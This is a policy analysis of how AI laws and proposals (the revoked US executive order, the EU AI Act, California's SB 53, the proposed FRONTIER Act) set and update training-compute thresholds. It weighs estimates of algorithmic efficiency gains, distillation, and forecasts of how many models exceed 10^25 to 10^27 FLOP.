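No official has yet changed a compute threshold under any of the procedures described above. The Secretary of Commerce kept the executive order's threshold at 10^26 until the order was revoked, the European Commission has kept the AI Act's at 10^25, and California's first recommendations are due on 1 January 2027. This comparison therefore relies on the wording of the laws and bills, and on estimates of how long each step would take.

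| Instrument | Who decides | Standard | Who can block a change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting four other officials | Update "as needed" | The president; the courts | None stated |
| AI Act | European Commission | Reflect the state of the art | Parliament or Council; the EU courts | None stated, but the Act's definitions favour following the frontier |
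| SB 53 | Legislature and governor | None that binds them; the department's advice must aim at the frontier | Either house; the governor, by veto | Usually up, if legislators follow that aim |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others | The courts; Congress, by passing a law | Up only |
| Anthropic's framework (proposed) | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Mentions only that dangerous models may come to need less compute |

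Under all of these arrangements, the number stays the same if nobody acts, even though the models above and below it keep changing.

In the EU, a new number takes effect if Parliament and Council ignore the delegated act for three months, whereas in California nothing changes if the Legislature ignores the department's report. A proposed change is therefore much more likely to succeed in the EU. But the Commission still has to propose one, and the executive order's history suggests that an easy procedure isn't enough to get the number changed.

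The standards also affect which reasons can justify a change. Heim and Koessler criticise Article 51(3) of the AI Act for omitting two important reasons, better knowledge of which models are risky and changes in how well society can cope with them. If banks and hospitals became much better at repelling AI-assisted attacks, the Commission would struggle to use that to justify a higher threshold, because the state of the art in AI would be the same. The Under Secretary could cite the improvement directly, because the FRONTIER Act's test is catastrophic risk.

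### If smaller models catch up

Suppose that on 15 January 2027 each regulator learns that models trained with a third of the compute in its threshold match the best models of 2026. To cover them, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 3 × 10^25, and a threshold of 10^25 to about 3 × 10^24. The table treats the executive order as still in force and each federal proposal as if Congress had passed it. The drafting times are estimates for a regulator in a hurry.

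| Procedure | Steps after 15 January 2027 | Earliest binding change |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, by survey | Six weeks to redefine the conditions and consult the four officials, then a new survey | Early March 2027 |
| Executive order, if BIS had finished its 2024 rule | Six weeks of drafting, 30 days of public comment, six weeks to finish the rule, 30 days before it takes effect | June 2027 |
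| AI Act | Six weeks of drafting and expert consultation, six weeks for public comment and adoption, three months for objections, one to three weeks to publish | Second half of July 2027, or October if Parliament or Council extends the objection period |
| SB 53, urgent bill | About a month before a committee can hear the bill, two-thirds votes in both houses, signature | April 2027 |
| SB 53, ordinary bill | Passage by September, signature by October | 1 January 2028 |
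| FRONTIER Act | The Under Secretary cannot lower the number, so Congress must pass a law | No date |
| Anthropic's framework, if the agency may amend the criteria | The same rulemaking steps as for BIS | June 2027 |
| Anthropic's framework, if the agency only reviews them | Congress must pass a law | No date |

The dates for federal rules are optimistic. BIS proposed its reporting rule in September 2024 and still hadn't finished it when the president changed four months later. The European timetable can't get much shorter unless both Parliament and Council agree early. Some EU laws, such as the one on agricultural markets, let an urgent delegated act apply at once, but the AI Act's rules on delegated acts (European Commission, *Article 97*) contain no such procedure.

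California could be the second-fastest if legislators pass an urgent bill, or one of the slowest if they wait for expert advice. An urgent bill needs broad agreement, which is most likely after an accident. The finding would arrive two weeks after the California Department of Technology's first report is due, so legislators who wanted the department's advice would have to wait for the second report, due on 1 January 2028. An ordinary bill based on that report would take effect on 1 January 2029, almost two years after the finding. For the first report, the deadline for public submissions on the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page was seven months before the due date. If the department uses the same timetable again, a researcher who submits the evidence in July 2027 will miss the second report too.

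The FRONTIER Act would allow a faster response to a finding in the opposite direction. If the Under Secretary learned that models just above 10^26 were harmless, the same rulemaking steps could produce a final rule in May 2027. The increase could then take effect in early November, after the bill's minimum wait of 180 days.

The timetable matters only if the finding that smaller models match last year's best is a good legal reason to lower the threshold. Under the two laws now in force it may not be, because this year's best models may be well ahead of the smaller ones. The AI Act compares a model's capabilities with those of "the most advanced" models. Heim and Koessler read this as a group that changes over time, because lawmakers who meant the leading models of a particular date would have specified the date for legal certainty. On that reading, the Commission would have little reason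 to lower the threshold unless the smaller models were also close to the current frontier. California's department would face the same difficulty, since its recommendations should make the definition apply to models at the frontier.

The executive order and the FRONTIER Act focus more on danger. If last year's best models could help a non-expert build a biological weapon, models that match them probably can too, even if the leading models are now far more capable. The finding would therefore give the Under Secretary a strong reason to lower the threshold but no power to do it.

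### Letting a formula move the number

All of these procedures need somebody to decide on a new number. Heim and Koessler distinguish a fixed value that regulators update from a dynamic value that moves according to a rule. They give two examples of the dynamic kind. One ties the threshold to the model with the most training compute at any given time, and the other sets it an order of magnitude below that model:

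T = C_max ÷ 10

Here T is the threshold and C_max is the compute of the largest training run so far. If that run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. This threshold is frontier-relative because it would rise whenever a developer set a new compute record.

A constant-capability threshold needs a different formula. If T_0 is the original threshold, t is the number of years since the law took effect, and h is the number of years in which the compute needed for a given capability halves, then:

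T = T_0 × 2^(−t/h)

A threshold that starts at 10^26 and halves every year would be 5 × 10^25 after one year and 2.5 × 10^25 after two.

The main advantage of a formula is that the number keeps changing without anyone having to start a procedure, even when officials are busy, the legislature can't agree, or an administration has lost interest. A formula also shifts the burden of persuading legislators from those who want a change to the companies that want to stop it.

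Lawmakers already accept automatic adjustment of dollar thresholds. SB 1047 would have raised its $100 million cost condition with inflation, and Anthropic's framework does the same with its revenue test. These adjustments cause little argument because they rely on price indices that statistical agencies publish for other purposes. No comparable official index tracks the size of the largest training run or algorithmic efficiency.

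Without an official figure for C_max, a formula would base the legal threshold on an uncertain estimate. That estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two, so the threshold calculated from Grok 4 could be anywhere from 2.5 × 10^25 to 10^26. A company planning a run of 7 × 10^25 couldn't know whether the law would cover it. The regulator could publish an official figure once a year, but it would have to rely on what developers chose to report, or get the power to demand the figures.

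The other formula is just as sensitive to the halving time. After two years, a threshold of 10^26 would fall to 5 × 10^25 with a two-year halving time, but to about 6 × 10^24, one-eighth as much, with a six-month one. The legislature would have to write one of these rates into law.

How predictable the threshold is therefore depends on the type of formula. If the statute fixes the rate, developers can calculate the threshold for every future year, though the rate may turn out to be wrong. A threshold tied to the largest training run is less predictable than today's fixed numbers because it depends on what a developer's competitors do. If one company trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would jump from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26, and the law would stop covering every model in between, even though those models would be no safer than before.

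A threshold tied to the largest training run can also move the wrong way. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, if the largest run used 10^27 FLOP, a threshold set at a tenth of it would rise from 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. But Sam McCandlish says that some of Anthropic's frontier models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If that remained true, the threshold would already be too high to cover these models and would then rise further, when the evidence called for a lower number or a capability test.

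Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should be able to update even a dynamic threshold. So a formula can't replace the procedures compared above, but it can adjust the threshold when nobody uses them. The most practical version is probably a short schedule in the statute that sets a number for each of the next three years, for example, and lets a regulator cancel or replace the next step. Developers would know the numbers in advance, and nobody would have to measure the largest training run every year. The schedule would still depend on a forecast, which is a good reason to keep it short.

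### Speed and legitimacy

In comments on a draft of the California working group's report, LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI) agreed that threshold values and the definitions around them would probably need updating. It also compared compute thresholds to speed limits, which governments set even though choosing 65 miles per hour over 66 is somewhat arbitrary. Choosing 10^26 over 9 × 10^25 is similarly arbitrary, but the choice between 10^26 and 10^25 is much more political because it can decide whether a company has any duties at all. That is a reason to give elected legislators some control over large changes, even if it takes longer.

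EU law lets Parliament and Council delegate only a law's non-essential elements. Changing the AI Act's 10^25 threshold falls well within that limit because the number creates only a presumption, and the category still depends on capabilities. If the Act defined the category by compute alone, as SB 53 does for frontier models, opponents could more plausibly argue that the number was essential and that only the legislators could change it.

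In the United States, Congress can let an agency fill in the details of a law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts have applied this test leniently, and the criteria in the FRONTIER Act would very probably pass it. The House bill specifies what the thresholds should achieve and which developments the Under Secretary should take into account, such as hardware efficiency and the cost of training. A statute that copied the executive order's "update as needed" would be easier to challenge in court.

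US courts also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so Congress should state plainly that the agency may change the number. If Congress enacted the wording of Anthropic's framework, under which an agency "should review" the criteria, a court could easily find that the agency may review them but not amend them.

Flexibility matters more when a federal law replaces the state ones. Hashim quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on auditing AI companies, as arguing that if Congress overrides many state safety laws, it should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". As long as California, New York and Illinois each have their own law, one legislature can correct a number that the others have left alone. Under a single federal threshold that no agency can lower, a mistake would apply to the whole country until Congress fixed it.

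Congress could get most of the speed without giving up control by setting a range. The threshold might start at 10^26, and the agency could move it anywhere between 3 × 10^25 and 10^27, with public notice and written reasons. The lower limit would protect small companies from an overzealous regulator, and that protection is the best argument for the FRONTIER Act's one-way power. The upper limit would prevent a hostile administration from raising the threshold until it covered nobody. In the scenario above, the agency could make the necessary cut itself in about five months.

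### Runs under way and models already trained

A quick change can be unfair to a developer that has already planned or started a training run. Suppose a company begins a run of 8 × 10^25 operations in January 2027 and expects to finish in June. An urgent California bill that lowered the threshold to 3 × 10^25 in April would make the company a frontier developer halfway through the run, because SB 53 covers anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model.

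The EU procedure gives more warning, normally about four months from the published draft. The US House of Representatives bill gives the most, with its 180-day wait. But the Under Secretary can only raise the thresholds, so that notice goes to companies that are about to lose duties, which need it least. The bill also gives companies at least 90 days to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor when they become "large" frontier developers, for instance because their spending has grown.

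Models trained before a change are a harder problem, because the laws differ on what triggers a duty. BIS's proposed reporting rule depended on training runs that were under way or planned within six months, so a lower threshold would not have applied to finished models. SB 53's definitions use the past tense, so if California lowered its number to 3 × 10^25, a company that had trained a 5 × 10^25 model in 2024 would become a frontier developer on the day the amendment took effect. It would have to report critical safety incidents involving the old model, but it wouldn't have to publish a transparency report for the old release, since that duty arises when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model.

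Article 51(3) of the AI Act has no special rule for existing models. If the Commission lowered the presumption threshold to 3 × 10^24, a model already on the market at 5 × 10^24 would meet it at once, and its provider would normally have two weeks to notify the Commission. The Act's extension to August 2027 applies only to models that were on the market before August 2025. The Commission could avoid a rush of notifications by setting a later application date for existing models in the delegated act.

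Under the FRONTIER Act, a higher threshold would apply only to obligations that arise on or after its effective date. A developer that should have reported an incident in October would still have to report it even if an increase in November took its model out of the law's scope. This is a sensible rule because it depends only on when the obligation arose, so nobody has to establish when training began or ended.

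A regulator that lowers a threshold also has to decide which new models stay exempt under the old one. Exempting every model whose training began before the change would be generous to developers, but it would encourage them to start large runs early. It would also be hard to apply, since a developer can keep training a model with reinforcement learning for months or years. A cutoff based on the release date is easier for outsiders to check, but it needs a separate rule for powerful models that companies use only internally. With about six months' notice, most developers could finish a run already under way or prepare for the new duties.

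For models released before the cutoff, the law should impose only duties that are still useful, such as testing a model that is still in use and reporting incidents that involve it.

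## Does greater training efficiency call for a lower threshold?

The usual reason for lowering a compute threshold is that training methods improve. The argument runs like this:

1. The law aims at models with a certain level of capability, because that level is dangerous.
2. Each year, developers need less compute to reach that level.
3. A fixed number therefore misses more and more models that have reached it.
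4. So the number should fall as fast as the compute requirement does.

If developers need g times less compute each year, a threshold that keeps marking the same capability after t years is:

T(t) = T0 / g^t

This is the halving formula again, with T0 still the starting threshold, in a form that is easier to compare with published estimates (halving once a year means g = 2). Starting from California's 10^26, the result depends enormously on g:

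| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | After one year | After two years | Time to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 10 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 12 months |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The first premise fits the executive order, Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act, which focus on danger, better than it fits the AI Act and SB 53, which mainly follow the frontier. Where it holds, the next question is how large g is.

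### Why estimates run from 3 to 60

The figure of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each one predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, two long-established test collections. Their starting point was a scaling law:

L = A / P^α + B / D^β

L is the model's loss, P and D are its parameters and training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The researchers then let each parameter and token count for more every year, as if newer models were larger and had more data than they really did. They estimated progress as the growth rate that best explained the scores. This estimate implied that the compute needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes g about 2.7,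 usually rounded to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

This estimate covers only pretraining and ends in 2023. Extended over nine years, it implies a gain of about 22,000-fold, but Ho and colleagues didn't observe a gain of that size in their data. They also warn that they have no compelling evidence that extremely small models can match much larger ones.

The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), which covers models from March 2023 to September 2025 and includes gains from post-training. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher selected the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model and drew a line through them. The slope of the line gives the yearly gain at that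 level.

The slopes ranged from about 2 to about 30,000, with a median of 16. An average weighted toward the better-documented levels was 57, which is rounded to 60 in the title. Scher's overall estimate, which also draws on other research, is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

This method is very sensitive to individual models. The line for scores of 45 and above begins with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute according to Epoch's estimates, although training methods had not improved tenfold in that week. When a critic objected that Grok 3 and another very large model had too much influence, Scher left both out, and the average fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The critic also noted that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is,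 but still expected the compute needed for one particular score to fall about thirteenfold over the following year.

A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba also suggests that a g of 3 is too low for recent years. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, was trained with roughly a tenth of the compute and scored higher. At that pace, g would be about 40. Some of the newer model's lead comes from training it to reason at length before it answers, but the versions of the two models without this training scored very close to each other.

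Training efficiency can't keep improving 60-fold a year for long, though. If it had done so since President Biden signed the executive order in October 2023, the order's threshold of 10^26 operations would have had to fall to about 3 × 10^20 by December 2026 to keep pace. One A100 chip could perform that many operations in under two weeks at its rated speed. It is very unlikely that anyone could match GPT-4 with so little compute, let alone match a model trained with 10^26 operations.

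In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 study, gives a new best guess that training efficiency, including post-training, improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. Ho says the evidence is weak. The 2024 study assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date, and dropping that assumption could cut the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine. Developers also publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to measure progress in post-training reliably.

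Some of the lower estimates that seem to confirm the figure of 3 mainly concern the efficiency of running models, not training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a 2025 guess of about 4 from Dario Amodei and a study that found about 3, but the study looked at the falling price of running models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates into a g of about 2.5, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5, and is also concerned mainly with running models. These figures are more useful for predicting who will be able to afford to use a model than for a threshold based on training.

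Scher also distinguishes "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls, from frontier progress, which is how quickly better methods improve the best models. A constant-capability threshold has to follow the catch-up rate, so the higher estimates deserve more weight here than they would in a forecast of what the best models will do next. A yearly factor between 3 and 20 seems most plausible for the next year or two. That range is still far too wide to write into a statute, because after two years it puts the threshold anywhere from 2.5 × 10^23 to 1.1 × 10^25.

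A regulator could avoid much of this uncertainty by measuring instead of extrapolating. It could choose a reference model, find out each year which model matches it with the least training compute, and base the threshold on that model's compute. But developers usually don't have to report compute for models below the threshold, so the regulator would have the least information about the models most relevant to this decision. Developers of open models often publish the number of parameters and training tokens, which the regulator could use to estimate compute.

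### Gains that depend on scale

The formula assumes that better methods help small and large training runs equally. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small models with and without well-known improvements and measuring how much extra compute the models without them needed. Together, these improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Adding others from the literature brought the total to less than a factor of 100, compared with the factor of 22,000 implied by the earlier study.

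Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the older LSTM design grew with compute. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the compute levels of 2023, their results give a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

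If this pattern holds, g shrinks as the threshold falls. A new method might save a factor of ten in a run of 10^26 operations but only a factor of three in one of 10^24. Each cut would then bring the threshold to a scale where the next improvement saves less, so the threshold would need to fall more slowly than the formula predicts. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the experiments used at most about 10^18 operations, a hundred-millionth of California's threshold.

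The measured rate also depends on which older method researchers compare against. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger models that improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs but not at all compared with ordinary Transformers. For a legal threshold, the right comparison is with the methods in use when legislators chose the number. Progress since 2012 is therefore a poor guide to how fast SB 53's threshold should fall, because California adopted it in 2025, when Transformers had long been standard.

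### Distillation

Better data probably explains much of the recent progress, and some of that data comes from other models. In distillation, for example, a smaller "student" model trains on a larger "teacher" model's answers. A developer with full access to the teacher can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which contain more information than the finished text. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

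Part of this saving comes from how people count compute. Suppose training a teacher model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP and training its student model took another 5 × 10^24. People usually count only the 5 × 10^24 for the student, a fortieth of the teacher's figure, although the student couldn't exist without the teacher.

Researchers disagree about whether to include such models when they estimate g. Scher includes them, because developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones. Including them is the better choice for a legal threshold, since a student can be just as dangerous as any other model with the same abilities. But g then depends partly on business decisions. If the leading developers restrict access to their models, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI's employees from Claude, rivals will find distillation harder and catch up more slowly.

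Lowering the threshold is a clumsy way to deal with distillation. California would have to cut its threshold twentyfold, to 5 × 10^24, to cover the student in this example. That would also cover ordinary models trained with the same compute, many of them much weaker. The law could count the teacher's compute instead, but the student's developer often won't know it, especially if it collected the teacher's answers through a public service. A capability test would deal with distillation better, as would a power like the Commission's to designate individual models.

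Distillation also transfers only capabilities that a larger model already has. If the law covers that model, its developer should already have tested it for dangerous capabilities, and the regulator has some warning before distilled models with the same capabilities appear.

### Whether the same capability stays equally dangerous

Even if g were known exactly, the threshold might not have to fall that fast, because defences may improve in the meantime. Heim and Koessler argue that efficiency gains "merely define the upper limit" for how quickly the threshold should fall.

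A simple extension of the formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose that better defences multiply the compute a model needs to be dangerous by d each year, apart from any change in training methods. The threshold then becomes:

T(t) = T0 × (d / g)^t

With g = 3 and d = 2, a threshold of 10^26 falls to 4.4 × 10^25 after two years instead of 1.1 × 10^25. If d is also 3, the threshold stays at 10^26, and if d is above 3, it should rise.

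Nobody has measured d, and it surely differs between dangers. Defenders have a good chance in cybersecurity, where software companies can use the best models to find flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker ones. Their chances are worse in biology. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a somewhat weaker one. A threshold meant to prevent biological attacks may therefore have to fall at nearly the rate g, while one meant to prevent cyberattacks could fall more slowly.

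"Limit" is slightly too strong, because d could be below 1 if the number of attackers grows. The threshold would then have to fall faster than efficiency gains alone would require.

### Who meets a new danger first

Better training methods help the leading developers too. Pilz and colleagues call the falling cost of a given performance the "access effect". For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware both contributed to the drop. The "performance effect" is that a developer who still spends $1,000 gets a better model than before. So the largest spenders should normally be the first to reach new capabilities, including dangerous ones. Mid-sized companies follow as costs fall, and eventually individuals can afford to as well.

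Leading developers also keep increasing their compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. If g is 3, the combined yearly gain for these developers equals a fifteenfold increase in compute with the old methods. A developer that keeps its training runs the same size gets only the threefold gain from efficiency.

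A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's current model only once methods have become ten times more efficient, which gives society some time to prepare. That takes about 25 months if efficiency grows 3-fold each year, 12 months if it grows 10-fold and seven months if it grows 60-fold. The fastest realistic delegated act under the AI Act takes a little over six months. At the lowest rate, the Commission could wait for good evidence before lowering the threshold, but at the highest it would have to start almost as soon as the leading model appeared.

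Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the largest developers helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time". This is a strong argument against lowering the threshold every year as a precaution, because tests on the leading models are the most likely to reveal a new danger. The argument weakens once a danger has been found. If tests show that a leading model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, developers whose models reach that ability a year later need to test for it too, and some of them may be less careful.

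The leaders' head start can also disappear. Performance sometimes reaches a ceiling, as it did for software that reads handwritten digits, and smaller developers then catch up because extra compute no longer helps the leaders much. A leading developer may publish its model's parameters, which gives everyone the capability at once. Compute also doesn't always identify the leaders, since some of Anthropic's frontier models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

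The better policy is therefore to keep the threshold near the frontier, test models there for specific dangerous abilities, and lower the threshold when smaller developers are about to reach an ability that testing has found. The regulator would then know which ability it needed to cover and could stop lowering the threshold once it covered the models with that ability. An official would need the power to lower the threshold quickly.

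### How low a compute threshold can go

A threshold that is lowered too far no longer separates dangerous models from ordinary ones. In the EU, that point is 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission treats as a sign that a model is general-purpose. If the threshold for presuming systemic risk fell from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP, nearly every general-purpose model would count as having systemic risk. By the formula, this would take about four years if g is 3, two years if g is 10 and a little over one year if g is 60.

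As the threshold falls, it starts to cover developers with much less money. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, 10^24 operations cost about $700,000 in chip time and 10^23 about $70,000. Many university laboratories could afford the smaller amount, so a threshold of 10^23 would subject them to evaluations and incident reporting designed for some of the richest companies in the world.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers the threshold for a much stricter rule, an international ban on training above a certain amount of compute. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as does Scher, and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. Such a ban works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters of chips and if models below the threshold are safe. Efficiency gains undermine both conditions because they let developers train dangerous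 models with less compute. The threshold then has to fall, and the training it is supposed to prevent moves onto clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Developers might also split one training run across several clusters that are each small enough to be legal.

We can roughly estimate how soon monitoring could fail. A thousand H100 chips running at half their rated speed perform 10^24 operations in about 23 days. Such a cluster is about a hundredth of the size that triggered the executive order's reporting rule. A single H100 at half speed performs about 1.6 × 10^22 operations in a year. Starting from 10^26, the formula reaches that number after eight years if g is 3, just under four if g is 10, and a little over two if g is 60. The shorter times are doubtful if efficiency gains are smaller at small scale. But Barnett is right that compute rules would probably become unworkable if a single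 consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Barnett's plan would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, because a published method is almost impossible to take back. None of the laws compared here attempts this, and it would be much more intrusive than asking large developers for reports. A reporting law with a threshold of 10^23 would get forms from honest university laboratories but not from somebody who wanted to build a weapon, and a regulator that relies on developers' own figures would have little chance of noticing.

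One or two cuts are still workable for these laws, for example from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25 and later to 10^25. Heim and Koessler also suggest that regulators could set the threshold at about a tenth of what current models require, as a buffer against future improvements in post-training. If that buffer had to cover all efficiency gains, it would last about two years at a g of 3 and one year at a g of 10.

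Below about 10^24 operations, other controls become more useful than a lower threshold. Pilz and colleagues suggest restricting what an attacker would need besides the model, for instance by controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA. A DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order regardless of how much compute was used to train the customer's model.

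## Does the growing number of covered models call for a higher threshold?

The usual reason for raising a compute threshold is that more models cross it every year. Lawmakers wrote rules such as the AI Act's for the few most advanced models. As chips get cheaper and training runs get larger, a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models. Their developers take on duties meant for the market leaders, and regulators have to spread their staff across more models. David Sacks made a version of this argument when he objected to a federal threshold of 10^25.

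The argument for a higher threshold is strongest where a law is meant to cover frontier models, as in Article 3(64) of the AI Act. It also depends on how fast the number of covered models is growing, which is hard to establish.

### How many models are above each threshold

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP runs to mid-2025 and has 33 entries. Only two of them, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), have estimates above California's threshold of 10^26. Grok 4, released in July 2025, is the third model above that threshold. Epoch also found 22 models that it thinks are below 10^25 FLOP, though it can't rule out that they reached it.

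The 33 models come from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Counting models therefore exaggerates how many companies have duties.

Many of the entries are educated guesses. Epoch rates nine of the 33 as high-precision. Where a developer published too little, Epoch often inferred the compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, the method put Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

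The margins of error in Epoch AI's wider database are larger still. An estimate labeled "likely" is accurate to within a factor of ten, so the true figure for a model listed at 3 × 10^25 with that label could be anywhere from 3 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold, to 3 × 10^26, well above California's.

Two Tech Jacks Solutions reports from spring 2026 disagree even more. *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* (2026) gave a count of 12 in April, and *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026) raised it to "30+" less than two weeks later. Tech Jacks Solutions attributes both figures to Epoch and suggests that new releases, a change of method or both could explain the jump.

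New releases can't explain much of the difference between the two counts, because *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) already cited an Epoch total of 30 a year earlier. The figure of 12 probably covers a narrower selection of models. The May article also puts the growth in frontier training compute since 2023 at 44-fold a year. At that rate, GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have grown to about 2 × 10^30 in three years, more than a thousand times what Sacks estimates for today's leading models. Neither count is a good guide to the number of models in 2026.

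Counts also differ because people include different things. Epoch's main dataset covers "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited, widely used or expensive to train. This restriction has little effect on counts near the frontier but a large effect at lower levels of compute. In 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP and considered only 156 of them notable. Counts also depend on whether variants are treated as separate models. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training its earlier model V3 further, and Epoch's forecasts treat the two as one model.

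The number of models that the AI Act covers differs from the number on Epoch's list. The list includes three video generators (OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3), which may not count as general-purpose, and a Meta model that was still in training. The Act also doesn't cover Chinese models that nobody offers in the EU. But a company that substantially modifies somebody else's model may add to the number of covered models.

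### Forecasts to 2028

Kumar and Manning started from the total compute the world would use for AI. One analysis projected that it would grow 3.4-fold a year, while historical data suggested 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which produced a median of about 4.1-fold. They assumed developers would use 40% of this compute to train the models they release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. The rest would go to experiments and running models.

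They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of all training compute, and models in the next factor of ten took about 9%.

The forecast also depends on how much of each year's training compute goes into the largest model. Kumar and Manning let this share vary, mostly between 5% and 50%. If one training run takes half the total, at most one other run can be as large, but if it takes 5%, up to 19 others can be. The table shows the medians from 1,000 simulations, with 90% intervals in brackets.

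| Year | Total above 10^25 by year's end | Total above 10^26 by year's end | Total above 10^27 by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

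The totals grow by more each year. The median for 10^25 rises by 22 models in 2025 and by 48 in 2028.

Kumar and Manning checked their method by using it to predict the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% interval. This is a weak test because they had fitted the model to data from the same years. The first half of 2025 provides a better one. Epoch counted 33 models by the middle of the year, close to halfway between the forecasts of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. Three models above 10^26 by July is also in line with the forecast median of seven by December.

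There is much less evidence for 2026. In April, Bertuzzi expected tens of new models above 10^25 FLOP, which is consistent with the forecast's 32 additional models for the year. Sacks's figure of 10^27 for the leaders is consistent with a median of two models above that level. Sam McCandlish said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, so the middle column might be somewhat too high, but one company's models aren't enough to establish that.

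Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached similar numbers with a different method. It projects the cost of the largest computing cluster, converts this into training compute, and estimates how many models will come close to the largest model's training compute. In the median scenario, spending on the largest cluster triples every year and its training compute grows 4.6-fold, so each dollar of hardware produces about 50% more training compute each year, partly because training runs last longer.

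This leads to about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, while Kumar and Manning forecast 24. By 2030 there would be 235, or between 61 and 528 in Epoch's more extreme scenarios. Both forecasts for 2027 extrapolate from the same Epoch dataset, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. Even in the conservative scenario, the count grows about sixfold in three years.

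### A threshold at a tenth of the largest run

Epoch concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. Setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run (T = C_max ÷ 10) would raise it automatically. If the largest run grew from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

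Take an invented industry that releases five models in each of two periods, with every training run ten times larger in the second:

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the new models | 10^26, 5 × 10^25, 2 × 10^25, 6 × 10^24, 2 × 10^24 | 10^27, 5 × 10^26, 2 × 10^26, 6 × 10^25, 2 × 10^25 |
| Threshold at a tenth of the largest run | 10^25 | 10^26 |
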